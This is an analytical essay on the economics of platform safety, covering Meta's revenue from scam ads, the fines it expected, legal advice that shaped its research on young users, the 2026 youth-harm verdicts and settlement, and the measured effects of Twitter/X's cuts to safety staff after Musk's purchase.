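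After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, Meta executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. But Meta's revenue was growing fast. It reached $201 billion in 2025, according to The Desk's *Facebook parent Meta earns $201 billion in 2025* (2026), and 7.3% of that is still $14.7 billion. One reason for going slowly, given in a 2025 document, was that an abrupt fall in this income could upset the company's business projections.

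### Fines compared with revenue

Meta's staff were certain that the company would be fined for scam ads and expected fines of up to $1 billion. The November 2024 document put revenue from the legally riskier scam ads at $3.5 billion every six months, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". At that rate, Meta would earn enough from these ads to cover a $1 billion fine in a little over seven weeks.

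According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to tighten its vetting of advertisers only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy. But the plan that executives showed Zuckerberg in October 2024 concentrated enforcement on countries where Meta feared it would soon face regulation.

Under the budget rule set out earlier, Meta would remove the ads only if the expected penalty exceeded what it earned by keeping them. If all $3.5 billion were profit, even a guaranteed $1 billion fine every six months would not be enough. The fine would have to exceed $3.5 billion if it were guaranteed, or $14 billion if Meta had a one-in-four chance of paying it.

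Meta kept about 41% of its 2025 revenue as operating income, and at that margin the gain in profit would be $1.45 billion. That average probably understates the profit on scam ads, because Meta's data centres and engineers cost much the same whether or not a particular ad runs. Replacement ads reduce the gain, because Meta loses only the difference between what the scammer paid and what the next bidder pays. The last row of this table again assumes that replacement ads recover 80% of the lost revenue.

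| Assumption | Gain from keeping the ads for six months | Fine needed if certain | Fine needed at a one-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the revenue is profit | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $14 billion |
| Average operating margin of 41% | $1.45 billion | $1.45 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Replacement ads recover 80% | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

A guaranteed fine of $1 billion every six months would reverse the decision if replacement ads recovered more than about 71% of the revenue. However, Reuters doesn't say what period the $1 billion covers, and a single fine for several years of ads would deter much less.

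None of these sums includes victims' losses. In May 2025 Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, puts the associated consumer losses at more than $50 billion. A platform can be involved in a scam without causing it, and some of these scams began with free posts or messages rather than ads. But if removing the higher-risk ads prevented a tenth of those losses, consumers would save $5 billion a year.

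Checking every advertiser's identity would avoid much of the guesswork about who is a scammer. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. In another internal analysis, Meta estimated that laws making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, close to the highest estimate for verification worldwide.

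### Taiwan's fine per ad

In 2024 Taiwan's regulators told Meta to verify all its advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave the market than to disobey. Meta rushed to comply before the deadlines.

Taiwan's fine rises by $180,000 with each additional scam ad Meta runs, whereas a single fine for general failings hardly changes. Meta paid only about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. The threat of fines had worked, so a low total does not by itself indicate weak enforcement.

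Taiwan's digital ministry said the stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation by 94%. The ministry had also built software to scan ads and a portal for reporting them, so the declines cannot be attributed to verification alone. In Meta's tests in markets that require verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. Meta's auction system also moved many of the blocked ads to users in other countries, along with the revenue and the harm. Taiwan's results therefore overstate the global benefit.

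Facing the threat of regulation in Japan, Meta worked on removing the scam ads that officials could see. Officials were judging the company by searching its public Ad Library, so staff repeated the most common searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. After a few months, they went four days without finding any. Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta had feared, and Meta adopted the method in other countries. Stone said this was not misleading, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from the platform. That is true of the ads staff found, but after the deletions, the searches no longer showed officials how common scams were elsewhere on Meta's platforms.

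### The China anti-scam team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but allows Chinese companies to advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these ads in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. It calculated that about 19% of that money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta created a team to reduce banned advertising from China, and in the second half of 2024 such ads fell from 19% to 9% of the company's revenue from the country. Late that year Meta asked the team to "pause", in the words of an internal document, "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". It then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 banned ads had risen back to about 16% of revenue from China.

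Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its break-up. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg did. According to Lazarus, Stone also said the teams had doubled their target for reducing fraud.

Most of the temporary team's gains disappeared within months, though such a team may be reasonable if others take over its work and the gains last. In February 2025 managers also gave up the aim of making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere and decided only to "maintain the % of global harm" coming from China. Stone said this was part of an effort to put resources into the most serious harms worldwide. That might be a sensible use of a fixed budget, but it does not explain why the budget could not cover both those harms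 and the original aim for Chinese ads.

The crackdown probably worked, given the fall and the later rise. It is less clear how much of the effect came from the team, because Meta readmitted agencies and dropped other measures in the same period. The agencies readmitted after the pivot were bringing in ads worth $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's rules. Meta soon restored the freeze.

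At 2024 revenue, cutting banned ads from 19% to 9% meant losing about $1.8 billion a year in revenue from those ads, or $920 million every six months. That is nearly seven times the revenue loss allowed by the guardrail Meta set for the following half-year. To repeat the crackdown within that limit, Meta would have had to replace about 85% of the lost revenue with revenue from other ads.

In May 2025, after the team had gone, Meta staff discussed 800 Chinese accounts they had found running $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through large agencies that Meta protected from automatic removal. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, and first checked that ad growth staff did not object.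 Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

The China team could measure the problem and apparently knew how to reduce it. Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that Meta could simply drop the agencies with the worst records. The enforcement staff lacked the authority to do that.

### Regulators and courts in 2026

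In March 2026 Meta moved closer to the verification policy it had resisted. Meta (2026) promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, and said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as ice cream shops. The Record reports that when Meta was asked why the goal was not 100%, it said verification worked best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". A tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $20 billion, so the policy's effect depends heavily on whether Meta can tell which businesses are low-risk.

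Private lawsuits over scam ads have mostly gone in Meta's favour. In June a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' property ads (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Another judge dismissed a case about AI-assisted investment scams because federal securities law barred the investors' state claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In August Meta invoked Section 230's liability shield against a suit over ads that used real financial advisers' faces (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated.

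State and local governments are now suing Meta over its own conduct, which may be harder to defend under Section 230. In May, Santa Clara County in California accused Meta of knowingly profiting from scam ads, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026). The county argues that Meta deceived the public by promising that it fought scams rigorously. It also alleges that Meta can adjust the volume of scam ads to reach revenue targets, a claim quoted in Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The county makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning without direct proof.

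In October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, ten months after the US Virgin Islands, a territory, did so. The state alleges that Meta's tools helped to create scam ads and aim them at vulnerable people (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers and an outside monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). It also wants Meta to give up its profits from the ads. That alone would not deter a company that expected to escape sometimes, because it would lose the profits only when caught, but the penalties for each violation could add enough to deter it.

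The largest threat comes from the European Union. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. The Commission wants measures including advertiser verification and adequate training and resources for human reviewers, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year.

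If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum is about $12 billion, twelve times the most Meta's staff had expected. A 10% chance of the full fine is an expected penalty of $1.2 billion. That is more than Meta gains in six months from higher-risk scam ads worldwide if replacement ads would recover 80% of the revenue lost by removing them, but not if Meta would lose all of that revenue.

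## Meta's research on young users and the legal advice about it

Meta could use payment records to estimate what it earned from scam ads, but it has to run studies to learn about harm to teenagers' sleep or mood. People suing the company can then demand to see the results. By late 2022 Meta's lawyers were advising researchers on what to study and how to describe it. Courts have since disagreed about whether that advice can stay secret.

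### Why a company may prefer not to measure harm

The legal case against running a study has four premises.

1. A company often owes more in court if it knew about a danger.
2. The other side in a lawsuit can demand relevant internal documents, through a process called discovery, so a worrying study may end up in front of a jury.
3. A study that nobody ran produces no findings to hand over.
4. The company expects the study to add more to its legal risk than it brings in other benefits.

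If all four are true, a company that counts only its own losses is better off not looking.

There is good evidence that what a company knows can add to its legal exposure. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer protection law by hiding what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. The jury awarded $375 million in penalties (Fortune, 2026). A company that learns its users' ages also takes on duties that a competitor can avoid by not finding out. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limits the data that companies can collect from children under 13, but it covers a service aimed at the general public only if the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is that young.

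The third premise is weaker. Employees write messages about the studies they wanted to run, and those messages are documents too. Ignorance also doesn't defeat a negligence claim if a careful company would have investigated. American courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court applied that rule to a company that believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

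The fourth premise depends on what the company would do if it learned that a feature was dangerous. Suppose a feature is dangerous and the company doesn't know it yet. If the company never investigates, it expects to pay $40 million for negligence. If it documents the danger and changes nothing, it expects to pay $100 million. If it documents the danger and fixes the feature, it expects to pay $5 million for past harm, plus the cost of the fix. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of the study and the harm to users.

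| What the company does | Total cost if the fix costs $20 million | Total cost if the fix costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Never investigates | $40 million | $40 million |
| Investigates and fixes the feature | $25 million | $55 million |
| Investigates and changes nothing | $100 million | $100 million |

Research saves the company $15 million if the fix is cheap but loses it the same amount if the fix is expensive. The legal argument for ignorance therefore appeals most to a company that doubts it would pay for the fix. Facebook executives had turned down changes that reduced engagement, so researchers there had some reason to expect expensive fixes.

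### Research at Meta after the Haugen disclosures

Haugen's papers included Facebook's own studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. She could copy so much because employees could read a lot of one another's work on an internal message board. The New York Times reported that in October 2021 Facebook made some of the groups on safety and elections private. This made leaks harder, but it also meant fewer colleagues could find and use the research.

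Meta then changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children, politics, race, gender and harassment. The Washington Post described the change in September 2025, using documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. According to the documents, Meta suggested that researchers could reduce the legal risk of their work by involving lawyers, so that their discussions would be confidential, or by writing up their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". Vague findings are harder to use against Meta in court, but they are also harder for engineers to act on.

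Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former researchers on Meta's virtual-reality products, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superiors had ordered the evidence deleted. Savage, who had led research on young users, said Meta knew that many children under 13 were using its headsets and chose to ignore this.

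Meta called the claims nonsense and said the leaked documents had been selected to create a false narrative. It denied any general ban on research with young people and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

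Privacy law might well justify deleting a recording, although an anonymous note of the allegation would have preserved the warning. The number of approved studies is good evidence against a total ban, but it doesn't show whether lawyers shaped the studies' questions and reported findings, which is the more specific complaint. Checking that would require comparing researchers' original proposals and drafts with the approved versions to see which questions and findings were removed.

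### Privilege and the crime-fraud exception

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. It exists because lawyers can more easily talk clients out of breaking the law when clients speak freely to them. Privilege covers the communication but not the facts discussed in it, so a company can't make an existing study secret just by sending it to a lawyer.

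The crime-fraud exception removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to do wrong. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* sets out the local test. The side that wants the documents must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the advice. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial. Some courts also apply the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process, such as destroying evidence.

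Legal advice about safety research can be hard to classify. A lawyer who tells a researcher to stop calling a finding "negligence" is probably preventing a misleading statement, while one who says to shred the finding is helping to destroy evidence. Advice to drop a question from next month's survey falls between these cases, because the evidence doesn't exist yet.

### Judge Williams's order

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, and Meta began handing over documents the following January. In 2025 the District's lawyers told Meta that four of these documents might contain legal advice. Meta took the documents back and claimed privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private, and on 23 October 2025 she ordered Meta to hand them over again within seven days.

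The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was facing a large group of federal lawsuits over young people's mental health. They are messages between researchers, so they give the lawyers' advice second-hand. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove material showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives.

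Williams wrote that counsel had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research, to limit Meta's liability. If lawyers change a presentation before it reaches executives, those who could fix a safety problem may know less about it than the researchers do.

The District lost on some points. It argued that Meta had given up privilege when Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, denied in an October 2021 interview that the company commissioned research and then brushed unwelcome results "under the carpet". Williams rejected this because Clegg had not revealed any legal advice or made the statement to gain an advantage in court. She also rejected a complaint about how Meta had listed the documents.

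She accepted the argument about misconduct. Meta had not disputed that the messages were accurate, and she found probable cause that it had "sought and heeded" advice to obscure its liability while the federal lawsuits were under way. But she added in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct on its lawyers' advice. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports Meta's reply that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

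Meta asked Williams to reconsider. In January 2026 she refused, saying the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

### The California rulings and the defence of routine advice

Within days, two courts in California had reached the opposite conclusion. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported that a federal judge had declined to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, stated in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that these were the same four documents. Their brief supported Meta's appeal in Washington and is partisan, but it quotes both rulings.

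The federal court in California considered sworn statements from the employees involved, which Williams had declined to consider. It found no evidence that Meta had destroyed the underlying research, and held that nobody had irreversibly altered evidence "because the pre- and post-advice versions exist". On 15 January a state court in Los Angeles ruled that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, how to characterise the results, and whether to publish them, so long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. Opponents can still tell a jury that Meta changed the direction of its research, but they can't see the lawyers' reasons.

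The extra evidence makes the California rulings more convincing on whether Meta destroyed anything, but they are less reassuring about safety. If versions from before and after the advice exist, researchers probably revised something. A court can compare the two versions, but a product manager or executive may have seen only the second. A study that lawyers stopped at the planning stage has no earlier version to recover. Under the Los Angeles rule, a company can apparently take private legal advice not to study a danger, as long as it keeps whatever it has already found.

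The Chamber and NetChoice argue that Williams's reasoning would expose ordinary legal work to disclosure. Lawyers often warn employees that a court may read their messages, or point out that a draft presents one person's speculation as the company's conclusion. Almost any advice on reducing legal risk makes an opponent's case harder to prove, so a rule against "obfuscating" liability could cover nearly all of it. The two groups also predict that companies may censor themselves more heavily if they can't ask lawyers about sensitive documents in confidence.

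This is a strong argument for protecting advice about wording, because better wording can make a study more accurate without changing its data. It is a weaker defence of advice to block research or remove findings, which reduces what the safety team and its managers know. The brief repeatedly calls such advice on legal risk commonplace. If what Meta's lawyers told its researchers is commonplace, safety staff at many other companies may be working under similar limits.

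Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an unusual order that would have made Williams withdraw her rulings. The court refused in July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court said it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The court left Williams's order in force but did not rule that she had read the exception correctly.

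### Clegg's request for wellbeing staff

Two months before the interview that the District quoted, Clegg was trying to get more people assigned to the problem. According to an unredacted complaint by Massachusetts, he emailed Zuckerberg in August 2021 to ask for more investment in users' wellbeing, warning that the company was not on track to deal with problematic use, bullying and self-harm. According to the state, Zuckerberg did not answer for months. Clegg sent a smaller request in November, and a finance executive replied that staffing was too constrained.

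The request was for dozens of additional staff. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal put the cost at about $50 million and compared it with the $9.2 billion Meta had earned in one quarter. On those figures, the new staff would have cost about half a day's profit. Meta has said that the states' complaints rely on selective quotations.

Meta added more than 13,000 employees in 2021, so "constrained" is an odd description of the company. It was hiring, but it gave other work priority. One refused request still proves little, since nearly every team at a large technology company asks for at least as much as it wants. Executives may also have doubted that dozens more engineers would change much.

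Fear of knowing about the problem also does not easily explain the refusal, because Clegg's email had already put the problem in writing. The refusal left the company with a record of the warning and fewer people to deal with it. In the invented example's table, this outcome has the highest cost.

### The verdicts of 2026

The first youth-harm cases against Meta reached juries in early 2026. The New Mexico verdict was about concealment. In a Los Angeles case about design, a jury found Meta and Google negligent on 25 March and awarded a combined $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn users about the risks of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Both companies have appealed.

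A $6 million award is trivial for Meta, but thousands of people and school districts have brought similar cases. A thousand awards that size would total $6 billion. Lawyers on both sides use early trials, known as bellwethers, to estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

The next bellwether case was brought by Breathitt County, a Kentucky school district with about 1,600 students. It wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counteract the harm it blamed on social media. Meta settled in May, shortly after TikTok, Snap and YouTube, so the case never reached a jury. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that about 1,200 similar cases remained.

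Claims Journal (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the school cases could expose the companies to a "collective theoretical liability of almost $400 billion". Breathitt's demand works out at about $37,500 per student, so claims from much larger districts could reach such a total. The estimate is a poor forecast of what the companies will pay, because districts would have to prove that social media caused their costs, and most lawsuits settle for far less than the plaintiffs first demand.

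### The August settlement

The states' federal trial against Meta began in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled before Zuckerberg had testified. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she also raised concerns at the hearing about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege. Meta denied all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*.

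The settlement covers 48 states, Washington, D.C., and several territories. According to the Free Speech Center, New Mexico and Florida did not join; New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

Published totals for Meta's settlement vary. Meta (2026) gives about $18 billion, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives up to $17 billion. Stanciuc's *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn* (2026) takes its lower maximum from court papers. PPC Land reports a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, citing New Jersey's attorney general.

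Meta says it will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years whatever its competitors do. It will pay another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and each pay a matching amount.

Most of the terms concern the product. By default, users under 18 are limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and improve its detection of children under 13.

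The settlement does provide for some research, mostly outside Meta. The company says the agreement will set up an independent social media research foundation, and that Meta will give it data from users who consent. Meta's lawyers should find it harder to steer outside researchers than the company's own employees. But those researchers will still depend on Meta for data, and users who agree to share theirs may differ from those who don't. For example, a teenager hiding heavy use from a parent might be less likely to consent.

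Meta says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers see potentially harmful content. An independent auditor will review its compliance every year for five years, although most of the terms last for ten. California says the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta's safety researchers have no comparable way to raise concerns without going through their managers.

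Neither Meta nor California describes a minimum number of safety staff or a required research budget. The closest thing to a staffing rule is a requirement to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, which Meta will need people or software to do. But the target, as California describes it, measures speed, and a company can answer quickly by wrongly rejecting reports. The auditor would have to check a sample of decisions to find out whether teenagers were getting useful help.

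### Whether the cost changes the calculation

Meta can easily afford the guaranteed payments, which average $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. But it expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion in a single quarter, roughly 12% of its 2025 operating income, and said its earlier expense forecast had not allowed for this. The states' case cost Meta about ten times the most its staff had expected it to pay in fines for scam ads.

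Clegg's request for extra staff looks cheap compared with a $10 billion expense. If the staff had cost $50 million a year from 2021 to 2026, or $250 million in total, they would have paid for themselves by lowering the chance of that expense by 2.5 percentage points. Nobody can show that they would have lowered it that much, because many of the harms in the lawsuit came from features that earned Meta money, and wellbeing staff could not have removed those features on their own.

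How larger legal payments affect research depends on what companies think they are paying for. If every legal payment in the invented example were ten times larger, the company would expect to pay $400 million if it never investigated, but $100 million if it investigated and made the expensive fix, so research would be the better choice. If only the payment for a documented danger rose tenfold, to $1 billion, never investigating would still cost $40 million, less than the $55 million for research and the expensive fix.

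The 2026 cases create incentives both for and against internal research. A negligence verdict like the one in Los Angeles makes it expensive for a company to remain ignorant of harms, while New Mexico's penalty for concealment makes it more expensive to know about a harm and hide it. The multistate settlement resolved claims of both kinds, so no court decided how much of the money was for harmful design and how much for deception. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. Meta can comply by studying those features and reporting the results honestly, or by doing less research and making fewer claims about them.

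Meta's lawyers now have a much stronger financial argument for fixing known dangers, but their argument for looking for new ones is weaker unless they expect juries to punish a failure to look. The appeal in the Los Angeles case and the remaining trials brought by families and school districts will show how reasonable that expectation is.

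## Twitter's safety cuts after October 2022

Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) shrank its whole safety operation in the months after Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion on 27 October 2022, whereas Meta closed particular safety teams while the rest of the company grew. Twitter's cuts are the nearest thing to an experiment on what safety staff are worth.

### Who left

Outsiders know the staffing figures because Australian law let a regulator demand them. In June 2023 eSafety, the country's online safety commissioner, sent Twitter a legal notice about hate on the platform. Over the previous year, eSafety had received more complaints about online hate on Twitter than on any other service. By then Musk had cut the company's total workforce from 8,000 to 1,500.

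eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* summarises X's answers, which compare staffing just before the purchase with staffing at the end of May 2023.

| Staff worldwide | Before the purchase | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
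| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The total understates the change because X kept most of its contract moderators, who were nearly two-thirds of the original staff, and made its deepest cuts among the engineers who build the software that finds abuse. In Repenning and Sterman's model of the capability trap, the moderators correspond to repair workers and the engineers to maintenance workers. The model predicts that performance will hold up for a while after such a cut, because old detection software keeps working until abusers learn to get around it. A study of the first few months could therefore miss much of the damage.

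X also told the regulator that it had become 20% slower to respond to users' reports of hate in tweets and 75% slower for direct messages. This is probably the most direct evidence of the cuts' effect, since a new owner or looser rules would not by themselves slow responses. A rise in the number of reports would also slow responses, however, and the regulator was receiving more reports of serious abuse on Twitter after the takeover.

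### Hate speech and fake accounts

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) published the best peer-reviewed measurements in *X under Musk's leadership*, which covers January 2022 to early June 2023. They sampled English posts at five random five-minute intervals a day and kept those containing a slur from a fixed list. They then scored each post with Google's Perspective software and discarded any that scored low for toxicity or high for sexual content. When they read 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful, compared with 44 of 100 before filtering. As a baseline, they collected ordinary posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell".

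| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on baseline posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

All four changes are statistically significant. The paper's text puts the last one at 4% in one place and 24% in another, but the averages it prints work out at 32%. On those averages, likes on hateful posts grew about twice as fast as likes in general, a much smaller gap than 70% against 4% suggests. Most of the extra likes on hateful posts came from an increase in the number of those posts, as the average likes per hateful post rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7.

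Posts with transphobic slurs more than tripled, posts with racist slurs rose 42%, and posts with homophobic slurs rose by about a third. Part of the increase came from a backlash in April 2023 against a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Hateful posts rose 44% even when the worst week is excluded.

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier study of the weeks around the purchase, found that hate speech roughly doubled. Hickey and colleagues later got a smaller figure, partly because they dropped a common insult about intellectual disability from the list of slurs. Their hate sample has only about 3,000 posts and excludes coded language and posts in languages other than English, so it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of the total amount of hate on X.

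In late November 2022, however, Musk claimed that views of hate speech had fallen below their level before the purchase, and on 2 December he wrote that they "continue to decline". X was counting views, which the researchers could not obtain for the period before the purchase. Hateful posts could rise while views of them fell if X hid them from most users, which was its stated policy. But likes are a fair guide to views (the correlation was 0.61 in 2023), and likes rose. X has not explained its method in enough detail for anyone to check, and its definition of hate speech differs from the researchers', for example in treating "cisgender" as a slur.

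Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". To test this, Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that seemed coordinated because they posted the same hashtags in the same order, shared the same posts, or were active at the same times. Each method identified about 4,000 such accounts among 3.1 million, and none showed a significant change in how much those accounts posted. Bot-detection scores were higher in a random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase than in a sample of 100 from before it. They were not significantly higher when the researchers sampled posts instead, which gives busy accounts more weight. So there is no sign that bots declined, and only weak evidence that they increased. The methods also make mistakes, and one classed the National Basketball Association's account as part of a coordinated network.

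### What else changed

The rise in hate speech began just before Musk took over, when the safety staff were still in their jobs, so the cuts cannot have started it. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users expected looser moderation because Musk had promised it. The cuts may have helped to keep hate speech high afterwards.

Several other changes would also have tended to make hate more common on the platform. Musk announced an amnesty for banned accounts in November 2022. He replaced the old verification system with a badge that anyone could buy, and in April 2023 X deleted its rule protecting transgender people from abuse. Even a full safety team would have had to leave up posts that the new rules allowed. Many users also left for Mastodon, Bluesky and later Threads. If the people who left were less hateful than those who stayed, hate would become a larger share of posts without anyone behaving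 differently. Their departure can't explain the whole increase, because the number of hateful posts rose as well as their share.

Comparing languages would better test whether the cuts increased abuse. Ownership and verification changed everywhere at once, but X may have lost most of its moderators for some languages and few for others. If abuse rose most where the staff cuts were deepest, the case against the cuts would be much stronger. X has the staffing records, but outsiders are now badly placed to measure the abuse. X cut off the researchers' free access to its data during the study, which left them with one five-minute baseline sample a day for 2023 instead of five.

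### X's advertising revenue

X stopped publishing its financial results when Musk took it private. Its advertising figures became public again in 2026 because it had become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which then sold shares to the public. X earned $367 million from ads in the second quarter of 2026 (Kirkland, 2026, *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz*). That was 66% less than the $1.08 billion Twitter earned in the same quarter of 2022.

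X's advertising business partly recovered in 2025. Jackson wrote that July that X seemed to have steadied and that some advertisers were returning, and SpaceX's share filing reports that ad revenue rose by $116 million that year, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*. But revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $83 million lower than a year earlier. It was still higher than the first quarter's $343 million, an improvement that SpaceX's finance chief attributed to a rebuilt advertising system. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's guide, says the filing attributes part of the first quarter's decline to the same rebuilding.

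Musk's own behaviour, which no safety team could have controlled, is a more likely cause of Twitter's lost advertising revenue than a general slump in advertising, since Meta's revenue more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026) lists Musk's profane attack on advertisers at a conference and his lawsuits against some of them, along with the company's abandonment of most efforts to keep ads away from offensive posts. Motyl and Ellingson add that many of the largest advertisers stopped buying ads after Musk appeared to endorse antisemitic conspiracy theories.

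According to one agency, the price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from about $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) quote these prices in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* and take them as a hint that advertisers may not mind toxicity much. They wrote before SpaceX published X's revenue, which was still far below its old level. If the agency's prices were typical, X was charging more per ad but selling far fewer, because most of the lost revenue came from advertisers who had left and whose spending the later prices don't reflect.

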